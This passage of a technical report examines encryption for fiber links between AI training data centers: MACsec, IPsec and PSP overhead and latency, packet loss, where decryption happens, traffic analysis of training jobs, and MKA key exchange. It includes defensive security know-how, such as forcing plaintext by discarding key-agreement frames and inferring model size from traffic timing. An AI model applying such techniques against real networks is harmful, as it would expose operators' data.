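Error correction in a coherent module typically takes a few microseconds, because the module has to collect a large block of bits before it can repair any of them. In Juniper's 50-kilometer test, light took 245 microseconds to cross the fiber, while the routers and transmission together added under 8 microseconds, less than 3% of the total delay. Queues can easily add more than the routers and transmission did. If one megabyte of data is waiting for an 800 Gb/s port, the next packet waits 10 microseconds.

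### An exchange of two terabytes

Suppose two sites are connected by 1,100 kilometers of fiber and train a model with a trillion parameters. Each site sends the other its 2-terabyte gradient at 100 Tb/s, using large RoCE packets and MACsec:

| Part of the exchange | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending 2 TB at 100 Tb/s | 160 ms |
| Propagation, one way | 5.5 ms |
| Sending the bytes MACsec adds | 1.2 ms |
| Encryption and decryption | 0.002 ms |

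The delay in the last row is added only once, not once per packet, because each packet starts entering the encryptor before the previous one has fully left.

Encryption therefore adds about 1.2 milliseconds to a 166-millisecond exchange, nearly all of it because of the extra bytes. That is 0.006% of a 20-second training step. The actual slowdown may be even smaller, because operators try to run the exchange while the GPUs are still computing.

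The most important assumption is that the encryptor keeps up with the link. The network card that Cano Aguilera and colleagues tested encrypted 1,000-byte packets at less than half the link's speed. An encryptor that slow would stretch the transfer from 160 to about 340 milliseconds. Link capacity also matters, because the transfer would take as long as the whole step over a single 800 Gb/s link.

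Distance on a map can also understate the delay between sites. In its two-site training test, NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. A round trip through a fiber of that length would take only 10 milliseconds. A longer cable route probably explains much of the 11-millisecond difference, which is thousands of times larger than the assumed encryption delay.

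A training step may also need many exchanges between sites. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) simulated one layout with 62 exchanges per step. If each exchange had to wait for a signal to cross 1,100 kilometers once, the waits would total 340 milliseconds, and encryption would add 0.12 milliseconds in total. The ratio of encryption delay to travel time is the same as for a single crossing, so a job that tolerates the distance also tolerates the encryption delay.

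On short links, encryption is a larger share of the delay. Light crosses a two-kilometer cable in 10 microseconds, and encryption would raise the delay to 12. But both figures are small compared with the 99th-percentile delays that Li and colleagues report from Meta's network, which are 40 microseconds within a building and 85 between buildings.

Li and colleagues at Meta and Harvard also simulated how a longer delay would affect a job with 100,000 GPUs. When they raised the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, training steps became 7% longer with data parallelism between the buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. If the effect is proportional, 2 microseconds of encryption delay would lengthen a step by 0.01 to 0.02%.

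### Keeping a long link full

Delay can also reduce throughput. A network card allows only a certain amount of unacknowledged data on each queue pair, which is RDMA's term for a connection between two cards. Once it reaches the limit, it has to wait for acknowledgements, so

$$\text{maximum rate} = \frac{\text{data allowed in flight}}{\text{round-trip time}}.$$

In Juniper's test, one queue pair reached about 32 Gb/s over 50 kilometers, which roughly matches a limit of 512 packets in flight with 4 KB of data each. Filling a 400 Gb/s card therefore took at least 13 queue pairs, and the engineers used 16 or more. At 1,100 kilometers, the same limit would allow only 1.5 Gb/s per queue pair, so the card would need about 260.

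Encryption makes the round trip slightly longer. Adding 2 microseconds in each direction to Juniper's 490-microsecond round trip would cut the rate of a queue pair by 0.8%, from 32 to 31.7 Gb/s. The engineers' spare queue pairs would more than make up for this loss.

The software that runs the all-reduce also needs buffer space for data in transit. Juniper's engineers had to enlarge the software's buffers to 128 megabytes before throughput in the test came close to the maximum of about 390 Gb/s per card. The routers' line cards support MACsec, but Juniper doesn't say whether the engineers turned it on.

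### What a lost packet costs

RoCE normally recovers from packet loss using go-back-N. If packet 1,000 is missing, the sender resends it and every packet sent after it, including those that arrived safely. A card sending at 400 Gb/s over 1,100 kilometers transmits 550 megabytes during one round trip. If all of this belongs to one connection, a single loss can force the card to resend nearly all of it.

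Recovering a lost packet takes at least one round trip, or 11 milliseconds, which is 5,500 times the assumed encryption delay. *OptiNIC* (2025) points out that one lost packet can block an entire all-reduce, so the other GPUs may have to wait too. A 2-terabyte gradient fills about 490 million packets, so even a loss rate of one in 500 million means roughly one loss in each direction per exchange.

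Long links also tend to lose more packets. Li and colleagues report that the loss rate between Meta's regions is more than 20 times that within a building. In their simulations, the combination of loss and distance was much worse than distance alone:

| Change in delay between buildings | Data parallelism | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1,000 microseconds, no loss | Steps take 1.07 times as long | 1.10 times |
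| 50 to 1,000 microseconds, 0.02% loss | 1.30 times | 1.93 times |

Delay affects pipeline parallelism more than data parallelism because pipeline parallelism sends data between sites many times per step, and a late delivery leaves the next group of GPUs idle. Data parallelism can overlap most of its exchanges with computation.

Some newer designs resend only the missing packets. Li and colleagues also suggest sending redundant data on long routes, so that the receiver can reconstruct a lost packet without waiting for a new copy. If the redundant data exceeded about 1% of the traffic, it would use more capacity than encryption does.

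Encryption equipment can itself cause packet loss. One early MACsec switch that Keysight tested wrongly padded 64-byte frames to 96 bytes, which made it drop packets. It lost about 24% of traffic with mixed frame sizes when all its ports were sending to each other, and it also dropped packets while changing keys. Encryption equipment also drops packets that are too large or fall outside the replay window. If a job slows down after encryption is turned on, the operator should therefore check the counts of discarded packets before investigating the microseconds of added delay.

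### Pauses and buffers

Networks can prevent some packet loss by slowing the sender before a buffer overflows. Explicit congestion notification (ECN) first signals the sending machine to slow down. Pause frames are the last resort, as DriveNets' *Scaling AI Workloads Over Multiple Sites through Lossless Connectivity* (2025) explains.

Both signals take time to travel, so a receiver that relies on pause frames needs free buffer space for a full round trip of data:

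$$\text{buffer} = \text{link speed} \times \text{round-trip time}.$$

At full rate, an 800 Gb/s port sends 83 megabytes during one round trip over an 83-kilometer link, and 1.1 gigabytes over a 1,100-kilometer link. Encryption that adds 2 microseconds of delay in each direction increases both amounts by 0.4 megabytes.

Engineers disagree about whether long-distance links should be lossless. In *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing* (Hertz, 2025), Broadcom's Amir Sheffer says RoCE doesn't work unless it is lossless. The company's Jericho4 uses a large external memory to absorb congestion, so that pause frames from the long link don't stop traffic inside the data center.

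In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) call lossless operation over long distances impractical. They calculate that one 400 Gb/s link with a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds needs about 500 megabytes of buffer for each lossless queue, more than ordinary switches have. Distance explains much of the disagreement, because longer links need larger buffers. For a router with external memory, 83 megabytes per port is reasonable, but a gigabyte per port is expensive.

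In their simulations, a 250-megabyte transfer from a distant site arrived while GPUs at the destination were exchanging 4 gigabytes among themselves. The local traffic had priority, the switch's buffer overflowed, and about 91% of the distant site's packets were lost. The transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. The researchers propose storing the remote packets in spare memory at the destination until the local burst ends, which shortened simulated training steps by up to about 5%.

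However, large buffers can hold packets in long queues, which delays them by amounts that change from moment to moment. NVIDIA uses this argument to promote its Spectrum-XGS network, which instead adjusts the senders' behavior to suit the distance. The company advertises up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of ordinary Ethernet between sites 10 kilometers apart.

Variable delay slows training more than a fixed delay of the same average length. Software can compensate for a fixed delay by starting transfers earlier or allowing more data in flight. Variable delay is harder to plan for, and an all-reduce finishes only when its slowest transfer does. If an all-reduce uses 1,000 transfers and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of arriving late, at least one transfer will be late in about 63% of all-reduces.

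Encryption contributes a little to this variation. EANTC's *PTP over MACsec* explains that MACsec makes the delay vary and differ between directions. This is a serious problem for the Precision Time Protocol, which synchronizes clocks by assuming the delay is constant. Sending gradients doesn't require such precise timing, but an operator who also synchronizes clocks over an encrypted link should choose equipment that compensates for the effect.

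### The WhiteFiber deployment

WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs, has connected two data centers in Georgia with 83 kilometers of fiber. WhiteFiber (2026) reported in July that the link had carried 111.2 Tb/s in research and development testing, with a guaranteed round-trip time of 0.9 milliseconds.

Haim (2026) calculates in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that light needs 0.83 milliseconds for the round trip. That leaves 0.07 milliseconds for all the equipment, or 35 microseconds in each direction. An encryption delay of 2 microseconds would take up only a small part of that. Neither WhiteFiber's nor DriveNets' July announcement mentions encryption, so the result doesn't show whether the link would perform the same with encryption.

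DriveNets (2026) announced a commercial deployment of the project in July, while WhiteFiber was still planning its commercial launch for later that quarter. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reported in October that the service was available to customers and ran over 12 strands of fiber. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives a newer capacity figure of 136 Tb/s.

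The performance test was smaller than the 111.2 Tb/s capacity might suggest. DriveNets says engineers compared two GPU racks at one site with one rack at each of two sites. If every GPU has a 400 Gb/s card, filling that capacity takes 278 GPUs at each end, far more than a rack of this kind normally holds. Haim says throughput between the sites was close to throughput within one site, but this claim comes from the company selling the network.

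### Other tests of cross-site training

NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn is better evidence about a complete training job. Engineers first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split between the two sites. The share of the GPUs' theoretical computing power that went into training fell from 51% to 49%.

The loss was small because the software added up gradients within each site first and exchanged only the combined results between sites. It also divided each exchange into pieces and sent them during other work. This hid most of the 21-millisecond round trip, and the same technique would hide a few microseconds of encryption delay.

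NVIDIA sells the hardware and develops the software, so its test isn't independent. The test by Li and colleagues at Meta is more independent, because Meta doesn't sell such a network. They built a test network with H100 GPUs and spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long, and found that most exchanges took longer in direct proportion to the distance. A 2-gigabyte all-reduce was an exception, because it needed manual tuning beyond 100 kilometers. Neither NVIDIA nor Li and colleagues report comparing performance with encryption on and off.

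### Training that synchronizes rarely

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces how often sites have to communicate. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights, use the result to update a shared model and start again from it. In the original experiments, eight groups of accelerators matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

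For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, with 20-second steps and 2 terabytes per exchange, the difference looks like this:

| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time between exchanges | 20 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Average traffic in each direction | 800 Gb/s | 1.6 Gb/s |
| Time spent waiting with one 800 Gb/s link and no overlap | 50% | 0.2% |

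MACsec would lengthen each exchange on the 800 Gb/s link by about 0.15 seconds. That delay and the 5.5 milliseconds of propagation are insignificant because exchanges happen only once every 2.8 hours. Even a lost packet barely slows the job, because its delay is spread over thousands of seconds of computing.

The original method still sends everything in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, a successor from 2025, exchanges one part of the model at a time, continues training during the transfer and uses fewer bits per number. The Streaming DiLoCo paper reported that this reduced the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100. Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 method that needed 1.7 Gb/s in simulation instead of 104, reduces it by a factor of about 60. These factors come from different models and setups, so they don't show which method is best.

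However, these methods change the training calculation, so the resulting model can differ from one trained with synchronization at every step. Li and colleagues say that Meta considers only techniques that leave the calculation unchanged, because others could complicate tuning and debugging the models. Operators with the same policy still need links that can carry a full gradient at every step.

At 1.6 Gb/s, an operator might not need encryption hardware, since software MACsec reached 13 Gb/s with large packets in the test by Cano Aguilera and colleagues. But a site that restarts after a failure has to fetch the job's state, which is about 6 terabytes for this model. That would take an hour at 13 Gb/s, or one minute over an 800 Gb/s link with line-rate encryption.

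## Where should encryption end, and what remains exposed?

Line-rate encryption uses so little capacity and adds so little delay that an operator can choose a method mainly by where it decrypts the traffic. The device that decrypts it is called the termination point. Anyone who controls this device, or any equipment that handles the traffic afterwards, can read the data.

### Five termination points

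| Termination point | Where plaintext exists | Devices an attacker could use to read it | What the operator can monitor | Session keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or host | Inside the two machines | Either machine | Addresses, sizes and timing | At least one per pair of programs |
| Network card | The machines and their cards | Either machine or card | Addresses, sizes, timing and any readable headers | One per connection, pair of cards or job |
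| Inter-site router | Switches, cables and routers at each site | Any of those switches or routers | Full packets inside each site | One per link or tunnel |
| Coherent module | Each site, up to and including the module | Any switch, router or module | Full packets, up to the router's outer port | One per wavelength |
| Separate optical box | Each site, plus the cable from router to box | Any switch, router or box | Full packets, up to the box | 1 to 16 per 800 Gb/s wavelength |

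Encrypting in the accelerator or host protects the most, but software encryption is too slow for RDMA. The accelerator could also do the encryption itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's AI computing, mentions this option for accelerators that use confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the rest of the machine.

When the network card encrypts traffic, the switches and routers never handle plaintext, but the host machine still does. An attacker who controls the host's operating system can read that plaintext, along with the connection keys that PSP keeps in the sending machine's memory.

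Encrypting in the router, the coherent module or the optical box gives nearly the same protection when all three are in the same guarded room. Encrypting in the box protects less if the box is in a carrier's room elsewhere in a shared building, because the cable from the router then carries readable traffic outside the operator's space.

A stolen device is less dangerous than one an attacker controls while it is running. Removing a router or module breaks the link, so the operator notices and can replace the keys. A stolen router may still contain the long-lived MACsec key (CAK), which would let the thief pose as that router until the operator replaces the key. A module needs only the short-lived session key (SAK) if the router's software handles key agreement. An attacker who takes over a running router can use its monitoring functions to copy packets while the link works normally.

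The number of keys depends on which devices communicate with each other. Suppose two regions have 50,000 network cards each and 20,000 wavelengths between them. MACsec in the modules needs 20,000 session keys, because both directions of a link can share one. If each card exchanges data with one partner in the other region, IPsec in the cards needs 100,000 keys, one for each direction. If every card had to reach every card in the other region, IPsec would need 5 billion.

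Ultra Ethernet avoids the problem by giving a group key to each security domain, whose members all trust each other, as heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* explains. But anyone who steals that key can read the whole domain's traffic, whereas a stolen MACsec session key exposes one link until the next key change.

Encrypting closer to the accelerator also limits legitimate inspection. The study of international agreements suggests that inspectors could attach taps to network cards or switches and record random samples of the data entering and leaving accelerators. If the accelerators encrypted that data, the inspectors couldn't read the samples.

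### A packet with a stop on the way

Suppose a packet travels from site A to site B through a router in a carrier's building, and each link uses MACsec:

1. The router at site A encrypts the packet with a key it shares with the carrier-building router.
2. Amplifiers along the fiber strengthen the light without reading it.
3. The router in the carrier's building decrypts the frame, because it needs the IP address to choose the next link. The packet, including its gradient data, is now readable in the router's memory.
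4. That router encrypts the packet again with a different key, which it shares with site B.
5. The router at site B decrypts the packet and forwards it to the receiving machine.

Nobody on either fiber can read the packet, but anyone who controls the router in step 3 can. Other methods change what each place on the route exposes:

| Place on the route | MACsec on each link | IPsec tunnel from A to B | Encryption in the network cards |
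|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at sites A and B | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |
| Routers at sites A and B | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |
| Fiber and amplifiers | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Router in the carrier's building | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |

An operator can also avoid the exposure by passing the wavelength through the carrier's building as light, without a router there. MACsec then runs directly from A to B.

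Unlike a router, a regenerator can pass on encrypted traffic without a key, whether the encryption is FlexO or MACsec between the routers. A regeneration site exposes plaintext only if its equipment decrypts the traffic. This happens, for example, if the operator built the site from two routers, or from two modules that each run MACsec on their own stretch of fiber.

Unencrypted traffic is easier to spy on at a regenerator than at an amplifier. The regenerator already recovers the traffic as clean bits, which an attacker might copy by taking over its software. At an amplifier, the attacker would have to divert some of the light and supply a coherent receiver.

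### Link encryption or end-to-end encryption?

Link encryption, such as MACsec between routers, protects everything that crosses the link, including gradients, checkpoints, storage traffic, the routers' own control messages and unsecured traffic from older programs. The integrator WWT recommends it for network cores partly because it treats all traffic equally and needs no separate session for each flow. Link encryption also stops forged packets at the first router they reach.

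MACsec costs little for an operator whose routers already have the circuits for it. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* lists no extra charge for using it on connections between customers' routers and Google's.

The main argument for end-to-end encryption is that the two machines don't have to trust any router between them. Google Cloud's *Encryption in transit* (2025) gives this reason for encrypting connections between services, which Google does with PSP wherever suitable network cards are available. A sender that relies on MACsec can't tell whether every later link uses it too. Tucker points out in *Comparing Encryption in Transit Options*, a blog post for the network provider Megaport, that the machines therefore can't check the integrity of the whole path. Tucker prefers encrypting in the application where possible, but concedes that this can be difficult or impossible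 to add to older systems.

End-to-end encryption can also have gaps that link encryption would cover. Google automatically encrypts traffic between virtual machines when they use internal IP addresses but not external ones. As a result, some connections to Google-managed databases are not automatically encrypted, even though they stay on Google's own network.

### Using both

If the routers run MACsec and the network cards run IPsec, each covers a weakness of the other. IPsec keeps data encrypted as it passes through a compromised router, and MACsec still protects traffic on the fiber when a program fails to encrypt it. MACsec also hides the machines' addresses, which IPsec in the cards leaves readable.

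Google Cloud recommends combining MACsec with IPsec and TLS for its customers' connections. Rambus, writing in Semiconductor Engineering, recommends combining MACsec, IPsec and the Ultra Ethernet security layer, but it sells engines for all three.

Encrypting at two layers also makes a complete loss of encryption less likely. If each layer were off for 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the failures were independent, both would be off together for about 30 seconds a year. A shared key server or a faulty configuration script could disable both at once, so an operator gets this benefit only by managing the two layers separately.

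Together, the two layers take up a modest 1.6% of capacity, which equals about 320 wavelengths across 16 petabits per second, roughly twice as many as for MACsec alone. The operator also needs cards that encrypt RoCE at full speed and a second system for distributing keys. Engineers investigating a slow job can't read its packets.

For a direct fiber between two guarded sites, MACsec alone protects against an attacker on the fiber. A second layer of encryption is worth adding when packets pass through routers in other companies' buildings, or when several customers share the network inside the sites.

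### What an eavesdropper can still learn

An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the traffic can still study its pattern:

| Encryption | Addresses visible on the fiber | Sizes and timing |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The two router ports | Visible |
| IPsec tunnel between routers | The two routers | Visible |
| IPsec transport mode or PSP in the cards | The individual machines | Visible |
| Optical-layer encryption | None | Hidden |

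Training produces unusually regular traffic. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured traffic from GPUs training language models and found repeated periods of sending and computing. The traffic volume could be calculated before a job started, from the model's design and how the job was divided among GPUs. An eavesdropper can reverse this calculation to estimate the model's size. If two sites each sum their gradients internally before exchanging them, each sends the other exactly one gradient per step. An exchange of 2 terabytes in each direction every 20 seconds, at two bytes per number, therefore points to a model with about a trillion parameters.

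This estimate depends on several guesses, including how many bytes each number takes. At four bytes, the same traffic would imply a model with 500 billion parameters. The eavesdropper also needs to see all the traffic or know what share a tapped fiber carries. On a 100 Tb/s connection, each of the 125 wavelengths would carry only 16 gigabytes per step.

The timing is easier to interpret. Someone who sees a burst every 20 seconds can count 4,320 training steps a day and notice when a run starts, stops or restarts after a failure. A competitor or a foreign government could use this to estimate how large a new model is and when its training ended, but not to recover its weights.

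A system that cloud engineers built for maintenance shows how much more they can learn with machine addresses. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe how a cloud provider monitors customers' training jobs without access to their software. Its input is a record of each network flow: start time, duration, size, addresses and the switches involved. The system works in three steps:

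1. It groups GPUs that exchange traffic, because GPUs in different jobs don't communicate.
2. It finds the long gaps that separate training steps. Within a step, a pair of GPUs whose flows are all the same size is probably using pipeline parallelism, while varying sizes indicate data parallelism.
3. It uses the data-parallel exchange at the end of each step to reconstruct the job's timeline.

With one minute of records, the system correctly identified every job and its type of parallelism. Its timelines were accurate to within 0.3%. An operator can therefore encrypt in the network cards and still diagnose many problems, as long as the addresses remain readable.

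An outsider would be worse at grouping machines by job than the provider, which had records from its switches and knew which GPUs were in which machine. A tap on an inter-site link misses all traffic within a site. With MACsec, the tap shows only the two router addresses, so the outsider can't group machines at all. With transport-mode IPsec or PSP alone, the machine addresses are visible, and the method is more useful to a spy.

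Links that carry users' conversations with a model can reveal some of what was said, even when the traffic is encrypted. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarizes several attacks on such traffic. In one, Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of streamed words and word fragments to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. These attacks work best when the eavesdropper can isolate one conversation, which is harder on a MACsec link that mixes many users' packets.

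### Hiding the pattern

Optical-layer encryption hides these patterns without using extra capacity. The equipment already sends frames at a constant rate, and once it encrypts them, an eavesdropper can't distinguish a gradient transfer from an idle period. Without this encryption, an eavesdropper can decode the OTN or FlexO stream and find the gaps between packets, even if the routers use MACsec.

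For operators that use MACsec, the remedy is MAC Privacy Protection, a 2023 option that packs frames into larger, padded ones (IEEE 802.1, *802.1AEdk*). *MAC Privacy Protection Overview* (Fedyk, 2022) describes two ways to send these larger frames. A privacy frame hides the original addresses and can round up the size, but its timing still follows the traffic. A privacy channel sends fixed-size frames at regular intervals and fills them with padding when there is no data.

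Seaman (2019) warned in *MAC Privacy protection* that packing and padding take time and bandwidth. He considered constant-rate sending suitable where bandwidth would otherwise go unused, and packing most attractive where a frame's travel time is several times the time needed to send it. Long fiber links between AI sites meet both conditions. At 800 Gb/s, a 9,000-byte frame takes 0.09 microseconds to send, the time light takes to travel through 18 meters of fiber.

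The larger drawback is the bandwidth that the channel reserves. Sending 2 terabytes every 20 seconds uses an average of 0.8 Tb/s. To keep the 160-millisecond exchange, a privacy channel has to run at 100 Tb/s all the time, and over 99% of what it sends is padding. This matters little on an otherwise idle fiber that the operator owns. On a shared connection, a 10 Tb/s channel would free most of the capacity but lengthen the exchange to 1.6 seconds. If the job couldn't compute during the extra time, each step would take about 7% longer.

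Operators can weaken the protection by tailoring it to particular traffic. Seaman (2020), in *MAC Privacy protection*, notes that adjusting frame size and timing in this way can reveal what the traffic is. For example, if the channel speeds up whenever a training run starts, an eavesdropper learns about the run despite the encryption.

IPsec has a similar option. *RFC 9347* (Hopps) specifies a tunnel that sends fixed-size packets at a constant rate and splits or combines the original packets to fill them. The headers add 0.65% to the original data with 9,000-byte outer packets, compared with 4.02% with 1,500-byte outer packets. Padding each packet individually adds much more overhead. For example, a 1,500-byte packet in a 9,000-byte one needs padding almost five times its own size.

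Combining packets also reduces the number of Ethernet headers and gaps between frames. For large RoCE packets, this kind of tunnel loses only about 0.2% of capacity when full, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary IPsec tunnel. But losing one outer packet damages three or four RoCE packets, and the sender uses the tunnel's full bandwidth even when it has no data to send. Hopps therefore requires the operator to control the whole path if the tunnel sends at a fixed rate regardless of congestion.

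Fast hardware that supports 802.1AEdk is hard to find. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has written a Linux implementation, *MAC Privacy Linux*, but a constant-rate channel at 800 Gb/s would need dedicated hardware.

### When traffic loses its protection unnoticed

A link can lose its encryption and keep working, so the problem doesn't show up in the training job. One cause is a fail-open setting, which Google Cloud's *Modify fail-open behavior* describes as letting a connection carry unencrypted traffic if the routers can't complete key agreement. By default, the connection drops all traffic instead, and Google Cloud recommends fail-open only for testing and troubleshooting.

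Operators may set routers to send plaintext when key agreement fails, because the failure could otherwise stop a job on thousands of GPUs. But an attacker in the path can cause the failure. Key agreement messages have their own EtherType, so the attacker can recognize and discard them, then wait for the routers to send plaintext.

Maintenance can have the same effect. On switches from Extreme Networks, a port with key agreement turned on drops all traffic until the other end proves it has the right key. If an administrator turns key agreement off, unencrypted traffic resumes, according to Extreme Networks' *Enabling the MACsec Key Agreement Protocol (MKA)*. A router in strict mode at the far end will discard the unprotected frames, but only after they have crossed the fiber.

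Some traffic may also fall outside the encryption policy. Nokia's *MACsec encryption per traffic flow encapsulation matching* describes a default that covers all traffic on a port and an option to select traffic by VLAN tags. Nokia's *Tags in clear text behavior by traffic encapsulation type* specifies that a policy for frames with two tags doesn't apply to frames with one tag or none, so an operator who later adds an untagged service has to check that another policy covers it.

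Backup paths need the same check. If an optical switch moves a wavelength to another fiber between the same two routers, MACsec continues to protect it. If the routers instead send packets around a failure over a different link, the packets are encrypted only if that link also has MACsec. Links bundled to act as one also need separate protection. *MAC Privacy protection in Systems* (Seaman, 2020) specifies one MACsec instance for each link. If an operator adds an eighth link to a bundle and forgets to turn on MACsec for it, about one-eighth of the bundle's traffic crosses the fiber in readable form.

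Encryption in the network card has a similar problem. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a connection starts in plaintext and switches to PSP only when the application installs the keys. Linux has no software version of PSP to fall back on if the card doesn't support it. An application therefore must not send sensitive data until encryption is on.

Faulty software can expose traffic even when a router is configured correctly. Arista (2025) disclosed a flaw in its encrypted VXLAN tunnels, which carry Ethernet frames inside IP packets. After the software process that manages the encryption restarted, the router sent packets through these tunnels unencrypted. Arista rated the flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity and knew of no malicious use. MITRE's *CVE-2024-12378*, the public record of the flaw, shows that it was discovered internally and lists the corrected software versions.

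A flaw in Cisco's CloudSec, which encrypts traffic between data center sites, allowed an attacker between the sites to read or change the encrypted traffic. NIST's *CVE-2023-20185 Detail* attributes the flaw to the way certain Nexus 9000 switches implemented their ciphers. When CSA Singapore published *High-Severity Vulnerability in Cisco Nexus 9000 Series Fabric Switches* in July 2023, Cisco had released no corrected software and there was no workaround.

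Operators can catch many of these failures by tapping their own fiber and raising an alarm when an unencrypted packet crosses it. This check would have revealed Arista's plaintext, but it would have missed Cisco's flaw because the packets still looked encrypted. An independent layer of encryption in the network cards would have kept the data secret in both cases.

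## How do distant sites agree on keys and change them without dropping traffic?

Two routers hundreds of kilometers apart need the same session key before either can decrypt the other's frames, and they must replace it regularly while a training job is using the link. On a MACsec link, the routers use MKA to agree on keys and replace them. IEEE defines MKA in 802.1X, a companion to the MACsec standard.

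MKA only works if both routers already hold the same long-lived key, the CAK. The routers can create and replace session keys (SAKs) by themselves, but the operator has to install the CAKs, and a route on Meta's scale needs about 20,000 of them.

### MKA step by step

A CAK is 128 or 256 bits long and has a name, which is not secret. The routers never use the CAK directly. Each router derives two helper keys from it, with a key derivation function (KDF) built from AES:

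$$\text{ICK} = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{CAK}, \text{"ICK"}, \text{name}), \qquad \text{KEK} = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{CAK}, \text{"KEK"}, \text{name}).$$

The ICK authenticates the MKA messages, and the KEK encrypts each SAK for delivery. Suppose routers A and B have just started up, and A has the higher priority:

1. A picks a random 96-bit identifier and sends it with a message number and an authentication tag made with the ICK. The tag proves to B that the sender has the CAK.
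2. B replies with its own random identifier and a copy of A's identifier and message number. A now knows that B is answering at this moment, because an old recording couldn't contain an identifier that A has only just picked.
3. A takes the role of key server. It generates a SAK, encrypts it with the KEK and sends it together with B's identifier, which proves to B that A is live too.
4. B decrypts and installs the SAK, then reports that it can send and receive with it.

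Over 1,100 kilometers of fiber, these four messages spend a total of 22 milliseconds in transit.

Each router includes a priority number in every message, and the router with the lowest number becomes the key server. Ties go to the router with the lower channel identifier. The key server also selects the cipher and decides whether the link uses MACsec.

Everything in these messages except the SAK is readable. Seaman (2025) explains in *MKA optimization for group CAs* that this was deliberate, because it lets administrators diagnose a failed session without the CAK. Fewer people and tools then need access to that key.

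The random identifiers also keep a router from repeating nonces after a power loss. The restarted router picks a new identifier, so the key server treats it as a new member and has to issue a fresh SAK.

### Keepalives

Each router sends an MKA message every two seconds. If its peer stops acknowledging them, the router removes the peer from its list of live devices after six to eight seconds. Nokia's *MKA Hello timer* gives the same values for one of the company's routers. Once the session lapses, the link stops carrying traffic unless the operator has chosen a fail-open setting.

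A healthy link can also lose its session. Extreme Networks warns that under heavy traffic, lost keepalives can make sessions drop and restart repeatedly. It suggests a longer timeout, set to the same value at both ends, but the routers then take longer to notice a real failure. Giving MKA messages priority over other traffic is a better first step on links that carry bursts of gradients.

Even rare losses matter with 20,000 links, whose routers send a total of 20,000 keepalives per second. If each message had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being lost, and three losses in a row ended a session, about two sessions would fail per day. If the chance were one in 10,000, one session would fail every 19 months.

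A router can also stop sending MKA messages for longer than the timeout during a software upgrade. The 2020 edition of 802.1X lets the key server suspend MKA for up to 120 seconds while the link keeps using its current SAK. The routers can't change keys during that time.

MKA also has an optional faster mode that sends a message every half second. Each router reports which packet numbers it has recently used, so the receiver can reject any frame an attacker has delayed by more than two seconds. This limits the replay of old frames after a burst of traffic ends.

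### Changing the session key

The routers avoid losing packets by installing the new SAK for receiving before either of them sends with it:

1. The key server generates a new SAK, installs it for receiving and sends it to the other router in encrypted form. Both routers still send with the old SAK.
2. The other router installs the new SAK for receiving and reports that it is ready.
3. The key server starts sending with the new SAK.
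4. The other router learns of this from the next MKA message and starts sending with the new SAK as well.
5. Both routers keep the old SAK for receiving for about three more seconds, then delete it.

Each router always encrypts with a key that the other has already installed, and the association number in each frame shows which key to use. The three seconds in step 5 allow for frames still in transit, and light needs less than 1/500 of that time to cross 1,100 kilometers of fiber.

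The key server waits at most six seconds for the other router to report that it is ready, then switches anyway so that one faulty device can't block the change forever. If the other router doesn't have the key, it discards every frame.

Hardware can also fail to follow the procedure for changing keys, as Keysight found when it tested an early MACsec switch, so operators should test key changes under full load.

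### Three ways to place the CAK

The simplest way is for an engineer to type the same CAK into both routers, which takes 64 hexadecimal digits for a 256-bit key. WWT considers manual keys workable for a few links but not for a large network.

Google Cloud generates the connectivity association key (CAK) for its MACsec service for customer connections, and the customer copies it to the router at the other end. According to Microsoft, customers of the equivalent Azure service supply their own CAK and store it in a key vault, a service that controls access to keys.

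In a 2019 prototype by Hauser and colleagues, a central controller discovered the links between switches, then generated and replaced the MACsec keys for each link with no manual configuration. However, a switch that loses contact with the controller can't get new session keys (SAKs), while two routers using MKA can keep changing theirs without a controller.

In the third approach, the routers use certificates to establish the CAK. Each router has a private key and a certificate that confirms its identity. The routers run the TLS handshake inside an authentication framework called EAP. The handshake gives them a shared secret, and they calculate the CAK from this secret and their Ethernet addresses.

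EAP has a client and an authenticator, which suits a laptop joining an office network. When two routers connect, neither is naturally the client, so each may authenticate the other in a separate exchange that produces its own CAK. MKA then selects which CAK to use.

| Approach | Who else may know the CAK | What a router needs after a restart | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in | The engineer, and anyone with a saved copy | Its stored CAK | Typing errors |
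| Controller or key vault | The controller or vault | Its stored CAK, or access to the controller | One bad update reaches many links |
| Certificates | The authentication server, if it is a separate machine | A stored CAK, or a working server and valid certificates | Certificates expire |

Certificates are the best choice for a large network because the routers can get a fresh CAK without anyone handling it. But operators need to plan expiry dates, because thousands of certificates issued on one day with the same lifetime will all expire together.

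### Replacing a CAK

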